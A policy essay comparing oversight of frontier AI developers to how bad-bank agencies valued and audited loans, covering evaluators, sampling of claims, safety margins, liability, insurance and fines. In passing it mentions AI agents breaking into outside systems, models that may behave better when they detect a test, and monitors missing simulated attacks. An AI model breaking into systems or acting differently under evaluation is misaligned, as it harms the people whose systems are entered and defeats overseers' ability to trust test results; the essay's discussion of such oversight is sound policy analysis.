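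Lawsuits are a harder problem. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear having to hand over an evaluator's findings too. The two sides can agree to ask a court for confidential treatment, but they can't guarantee that the court will grant it.

Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. A bank could not improve a building by reading the valuer's notes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work where the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' material, but only on small systems. Transluce will work on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, which probably protects OpenAI's secrets better than it protects Transluce's tests.

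### Why a model is harder to value than a building

NAMA's reviewers could revalue an office block because valuers share a method and NAMA had fixed the valuation date. There is no agreed method for measuring the risk from a frontier model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different results without either making a mistake.

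Under the Swiss rule for UBS's assets, the fund paid the lower of two values without deciding which was right. A regulator could similarly use the more worrying of two estimates. If a developer reports that its monitors miss 2% of simulated attacks and an outside evaluator finds 10%, the regulator would assume 10% until the developer explained the difference. This works only for quantities that both sides measure on the same scale, so it would not help if one side offered a test score and the other an opinion.

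There is also evidence that AI models may behave differently during tests, which buildings do not.

Loan valuations and assessments of AI models both go out of date. The fall in Irish property prices after November 2009 was outside the banks' control, but a developer changes its model itself, so it knows about each change and a regulator can require it to report them. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that specify the model version and safety settings they cover and lapse when these change materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release would trigger a review, and software would monitor the settings that change daily. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should make a certificate lapse.

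### Too few evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to OpenAI for four months. If the staff estimate is right, that is about a third of the organisation working on one developer.

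Like NAMA, AI auditors could rely on outside help, with a specialist leading accountants, law firms, security testers and academics. This team could check records, access controls and incident logs. Judging whether training has made a model deceptive takes rarer skills, and a law that demanded such judgments from every developer at once would probably lead to careless ones.

Developers also object that checks cause delay. Evaluators can test intermediate versions while training continues, so they need not delay a release unless they find a problem. Skipping the checks can also cause delays. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack temporarily slowed its model development and came at great cost. Audit fees are small by comparison. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of the revenue at which California counts a company as large.

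### How many claims to check

With so few evaluators, a regulator cannot check every claim and might pick claims at random. Suppose a developer makes thousands of claims, 5% of them are false, and the regulator recognises every false claim it checks. The chance that 45 randomly chosen claims are all true is 0.95^45, or about 0.099, so checking 45 claims gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that is false.

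| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The number of checks needed depends on their quality, but hardly on whether the developer makes 5,000 claims or 50,000. If the regulator recognises only half of the false claims it examines, it needs 91 checks instead of 45. If each check takes one person two days, even 45 checks take 90 working days, six times as long as METR's evaluator spent on the first Anthropic pilot.

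If all 45 claims turn out to be true, the developer may still have made other claims that are false. The regulator has learned only that a false-claim rate of 5% or more is unlikely, because a rate that high would produce 45 true claims out of 45 at most one time in ten.

Random checks suit large numbers of similar records, such as agent transcripts, monitoring alerts or training tasks. When one claim matters far more than the rest, the regulator should check it every time, because a random sample may miss it. Suppose a developer makes 200 claims and the only false one is that its safeguards stop the model from helping to build a biological weapon. A random check of 45 claims has a 22.5% chance of including it.

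They also fail when many claims rest on the same faulty test, because an evaluator who uses that test to check 45 of the claims will confirm all 45.

A sample of what a developer has disclosed also cannot reveal what it left out. Anthropic's fourth break-in was in tests that its first search had left out, so checking every transcript in that search would not have found it. Somebody had to know that the other tests existed, and an evaluator inside the company is more likely to know that than a regulator reading its reports.

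## Making the developer pay for errors

With only a few hundred evaluators in the world, some wrong figures will get past the checks. AMCs faced the same problem and protected themselves by paying less, paying part of the price later, or leaving the bank with some of the losses. An AI regulator doesn't buy models, so it can't lower the price. But it can withhold permission, and it or a court can make the developer pay for harm or for false statements. Since 2025, legislators, researchers and developers have proposed versions of most of these remedies.

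### Assuming more risk than the developer reports

A haircut covered whatever the AMC had failed to notice. A regulator can use a safety margin in the same way, by assuming that a model is riskier than the developer's tests suggest. The EU's code of practice already includes such a margin, but the developer calculates it. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the margin has to be quantified in the main assessment before a release, and it has to allow for gaps in the tests and for safeguards that may not work.

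A regulator can use basic statistics to set a margin that shrinks as the evidence improves. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model explain how to build a weapon, and its safeguards hold every time. Safeguards that fail once in 100 attempts would still survive 300 attempts about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so a cautious regulator would assume a failure rate of 1%, even though the developer could report zero. To lower the assumed rate to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 attempts without a failure.

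This margin allows only for luck, but real attackers may be more skilled than the testers, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. The regulator would have to increase the margin to account for both, and it has no formula for how much.

The margin a regulator adds to a developer's reported risk should depend on the quality of the evidence. Doubling every reported risk would be simpler, but it would reward understatement. If two models each carry a 1% risk, and one developer reports 1% and the other 0.5%, the regulator would assume 2% for the honest developer and 1% for the other.

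A margin also determines who loses when the evidence is weak. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers prove in advance that a model is safe, so doubt would count against them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would do the opposite, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If nobody could tell whether it did, the release would go ahead. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic called the proposals sensible. The drawback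 of a large margin is that people have to wait for models that would have done no harm.

### Permission in stages

KAMCO paid a provisional price for bad loans and settled the final price later. A regulator could similarly approve a model for a few vetted customers, watch what happens, and then widen or withdraw the approval.

A trial works well for common faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 20,000 uses has an 86% chance of revealing it. If it appears once in 10 million uses, the chance is 0.2%, so the model would almost certainly pass, and the fault would show up only after millions of people were using the model.

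Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to granting permission in stages. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which would make permission for the next model depend on the previous one.

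In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement, in which a federal centre would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this deadline rule would constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Khan also sees a legitimate value in OpenAI's design, because it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, though Anthropic's draft bill in October set a high bar for doing so.

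Staged permission should start too strict, just as NAMA's interim prices started too low. Once hospitals or software companies have built a model into their work, withdrawing it hurts them too, so a regulator may hesitate to do it. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it, because other people have copies.

### Liability as a first loss

RBS had to bear the first £60 billion of losses on its insured assets, so the British Treasury did not need to know exactly how bad each loan was. Strict liability can similarly reduce what a court needs to know about an AI developer. The developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so the court does not have to determine whether it was careless. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

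The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill for strict liability. It would let victims sue, alone or in class actions, and would void contracts that shift the developer's liability to someone else. A second model bill from the institute (2026) treats developers as manufacturers, and courts would consider how well a developer tested its model when deciding whether the model was defective. That brings back some of the information problem, since the developer knows most about its own tests.

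Members of Congress have several proposals of their own:

- The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft covers unintended actions that models take against third parties.
- Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents, and would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
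- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The Trump administration also favours liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when both the developer and the customer shaped what a model did.

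The main objection to strict liability is that it would hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on California's 2024 bill, replied that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If a developer could earn only 20 from a model but had to pay for 30 in harm, it would keep the model off the market even if society would gain 100 from it. Dean Ball drafted a statute to override state rules on how developers design and train models, but he would still leave ordinary lawsuits in place.

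Liability also deters too little when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would not pay $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent twice that much expected harm.

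In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral would probably go bankrupt, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money. These judgements use figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast, so both could probably pay more now.

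### Who would insure a catastrophe

Compulsory insurance could make sure that the money is available and give someone other than the regulator a financial reason to inspect the developer. Trout's example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets each plant's premium partly by what the inspectors find.

Trout expects existing insurance policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not help much. Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to buy cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. Insurers indicated that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects few or no offers of cover much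 above $500 million.

Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers did not set one up, the government could threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly. Owners of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so they have reason to watch each other. But rival AI companies may not want to open their files to an insurer that their competitors partly own.

Trout would not let a developer use an insurance company that it owned outright, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself, much as a clawback from a nationalised Irish bank moved money from one public account to another. Trout's employer insures AI risks and has an obvious interest in such a law, though it did not pay for the research.

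Insurers have the AMCs' problem too, since the developer knows more about the risk than they do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several tests for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance and that somebody can assess their likelihood and size. A catastrophe from AI does badly on both, because the developer chooses how much risk to run and nobody agrees on how to measure it. Trout replies that insurers got better at pricing terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, even with very uncertain models, simply because they had begun to think about it. Insurers can also make matters worse, and critics of relying on them have found cases in which they encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

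Catastrophe bonds would spread the risk more widely. Investors lend money at a high interest rate and lose it if a specified disaster happens. Some economists hope that the interest rate would show how large investors think the risk is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) doubts this because investors know much less than developers. Investors who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one would charge both the same rate, and the careful one would have less reason to issue a bond, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

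The same work discusses making the rest of the industry cover whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay. That would help victims, but an equal levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount. Trout thinks such compensation funds do nothing by themselves to reduce risk and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

### What a clawback needs

NAMA could take money back for an unenforceable mortgage because four conditions held. It could see that the mortgage had failed, and the law fixed what the bank should have received. The bank could pay, even if much of its money came from the state. And money could make good the loss, since NAMA had lost only money. For AI, the conditions hold for some errors and fail for others:

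| Error or event | Can outsiders see it? | Is it clear what the developer owed? | Can the developer pay? | Can money repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report of an incident | Yes, once the incident comes to light | Yes, if the law sets a deadline | Yes | Mostly |
| False statement about a test | Yes, if the records survive | Yes, the facts on the day | Yes | Mostly |
| Ordinary break-in by an AI agent | Usually | Partly | Usually | Mostly |
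| Risk estimate that was too low, with no disaster | No | No | Yes | Nothing to repair yet |
| Disaster with many deaths | Yes | Disputed | Perhaps not | No |

A late report is the easiest error to penalize. In the Medicare break-in, emails and internal records were enough to date most of the delay, and no expert had to judge how dangerous the model was.

A risk estimate doesn't make clear what the developer owed in the first place. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers usually set limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for how likely it is to cause harm. Many also count only the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 3% with the models already on sale and 4% with a new one. The new model adds three percentage points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the models already on sale.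 If every company measures against its latest rival, each release appears to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common limits. Those for cyberattacks and biological weapons are based on expected harm, and those for automated research on the pace of AI progress. Regulators could hold developers to common limits, but disputes about measurement would remain, as Anthropic and METR found when their estimates of the pace of AI progress fell around the threshold.

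A disaster that kills many people fails the last condition whatever the law provides. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, in which companies would face liability after a severe harm but no evaluator could stop them beforehand. For such risks, the state has to rely on withholding permission, because it cannot usefully reclaim anything afterwards.

The Institute for Law & AI proposed that developers face consequences before a catastrophe happens, for smaller harms that suggest one was reasonably likely. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $1 million of damage, and a court decides that one such break-in in 1,000 would cause $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $10 million, so the developer would pay $11 million. It would still be solvent, and the harm would still be repairable. But the court would have to estimate a probability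 that nobody can observe, and the developer would have a stronger reason not to report small break-ins.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day, and an honest report of one test would cost its developer ten days of sales. Leaving out the test gains the developer $100 million. If the regulator detects one such omission in ten, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the fine, so the fine must exceed $1 billion to make the omission unprofitable on average. If the regulator also confiscated the gain, the fine would still have to exceed $900 million, because the developer would keep the gain nine times out of ten.

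The last column shows how large a company must be for the EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, to deter a gain of $100 million:

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | Turnover at which 3% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $33 billion |
| 1 in 4 | $400 million | $13 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $200 million | $6.7 billion |
| Certain | $100 million | $3.3 billion |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the required fine. Even if the state caught every false statement, a $1 million fine would deter only those that gained the developer less than that. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York's limit of $3 million for repeat violations is also far below the required fine.

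Withdrawing permission can cost a developer far more than these fines. If the model earns $10 million a day, a 100-day suspension costs $1 billion. The European Commission can order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. But a suspension also hurts customers, so developers may not believe that a regulator would order one over a single misleading sentence.

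Better detection is usually cheaper than a larger fine. Raising the chance of detection from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 cuts the necessary fine from $1 billion to $200 million, and a serious audit costs a few million dollars.

The calculation leaves out the customers and staff that a developer would also lose if caught lying, so a somewhat smaller fine may be enough. But it also leaves out overconfidence. Trout thinks that founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident, and people who do not expect to be caught will discount even a huge fine.

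Big fines also fall on honest companies by mistake. If a regulator wrongly judged 1 in 100 true statements to be false, a fine of $1 billion would cost an honest developer an average of $10 million per statement, so its lawyers would tell it to say as little as possible.

### Signing for what is missing

The Irish banks gave NAMA a warranty that their loan documents were sound apart from the flaws they had listed, which made them answerable for omissions as well as errors in the list. A developer could similarly sign a statement that, apart from the incidents it had listed, it knew of no case in which its models had entered outside systems without permission. If a case it had known about turned up later, the statement would prove false.

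The statement would also have to list the records the company searched, so that readers could ask about records it left out, such as the tests that Anthropic's first search missed.

New York's register and California's ban on false statements help, but neither makes an executive personally answerable for a complete list, the way the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American chief executives answerable for their companies' accounts. Executives subject to such a rule may sign only vague statements, so the regulator would have to write the wording. Another gap, Khan notes, is that OpenAI's plan would let developers redact anything they considered a trade secret. Khan suggests filing the full version confidentially with a regulator, which could check whether it is complete.

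### Penalties that teach developers not to look

Suppose a developer can run a test for $1 million, with a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw that would cost $5 million to repair. If the developer does not look, outsiders discover the flaw one time in ten. The table gives the developer's average cost under three rules, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | If it looks | If it does not look |
|---|---|---|
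| Fine of 40 for any flaw, whoever finds it | 10 | 0.9 |
| Fine of 400 for any flaw, whoever finds it | 82 | 8.1 |
| No fine if the developer reports the flaw, 400 if outsiders find it | 2 | 8.1 |

Under the first rule the developer does better not to look for flaws, and raising the fine tenfold widens the gap. Under the third rule it does better to look, with any fine above $95 million. The example ignores the damage a flaw can do to the developer itself, which gives it some reason to look under either rule. But Karnofsky's remark about Anthropic's earlier policy suggests that the pressure not to look exists even without fines.

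Evidence-based safety margins help because they penalize developers for not knowing their risks. If a regulator assumed the worst about any risk that a developer had not tested for, as the British Treasury did with RBS's missing data, a developer that skipped the test could lose its permission.

There is a good case for protecting companies that report their own problems, because regulators cannot find most incidents themselves and need the reports to spot patterns across companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harmful events partly because even perfectly designed safety rules will not prevent every such event. A 2015 US law offers a narrow precedent. According to Roll Call, it lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking an antitrust case.

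Protecting developers that report a problem could also release them from responsibility for it, as Indonesia released its bank owners. OpenAI's plan rules out "blanket safe harbors", but Khan objects that this leaves open whether a company that followed the rules would escape liability or only have some evidence of due care. Some campaigners also doubt that goodwill makes companies candid. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

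A narrower protection would spare a developer fines for any incident it reported promptly and completely. Victims could still sue, and the regulator could still suspend the model. The developer would lose this protection if its report was knowingly false or left out something important. Victims would also need time to sue, because they may not know that anything has happened. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill allows six years after the injury is discovered.

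In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's AI task force similarly warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", though it did not specify the consequences. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in would have come too late to qualify for any protection.
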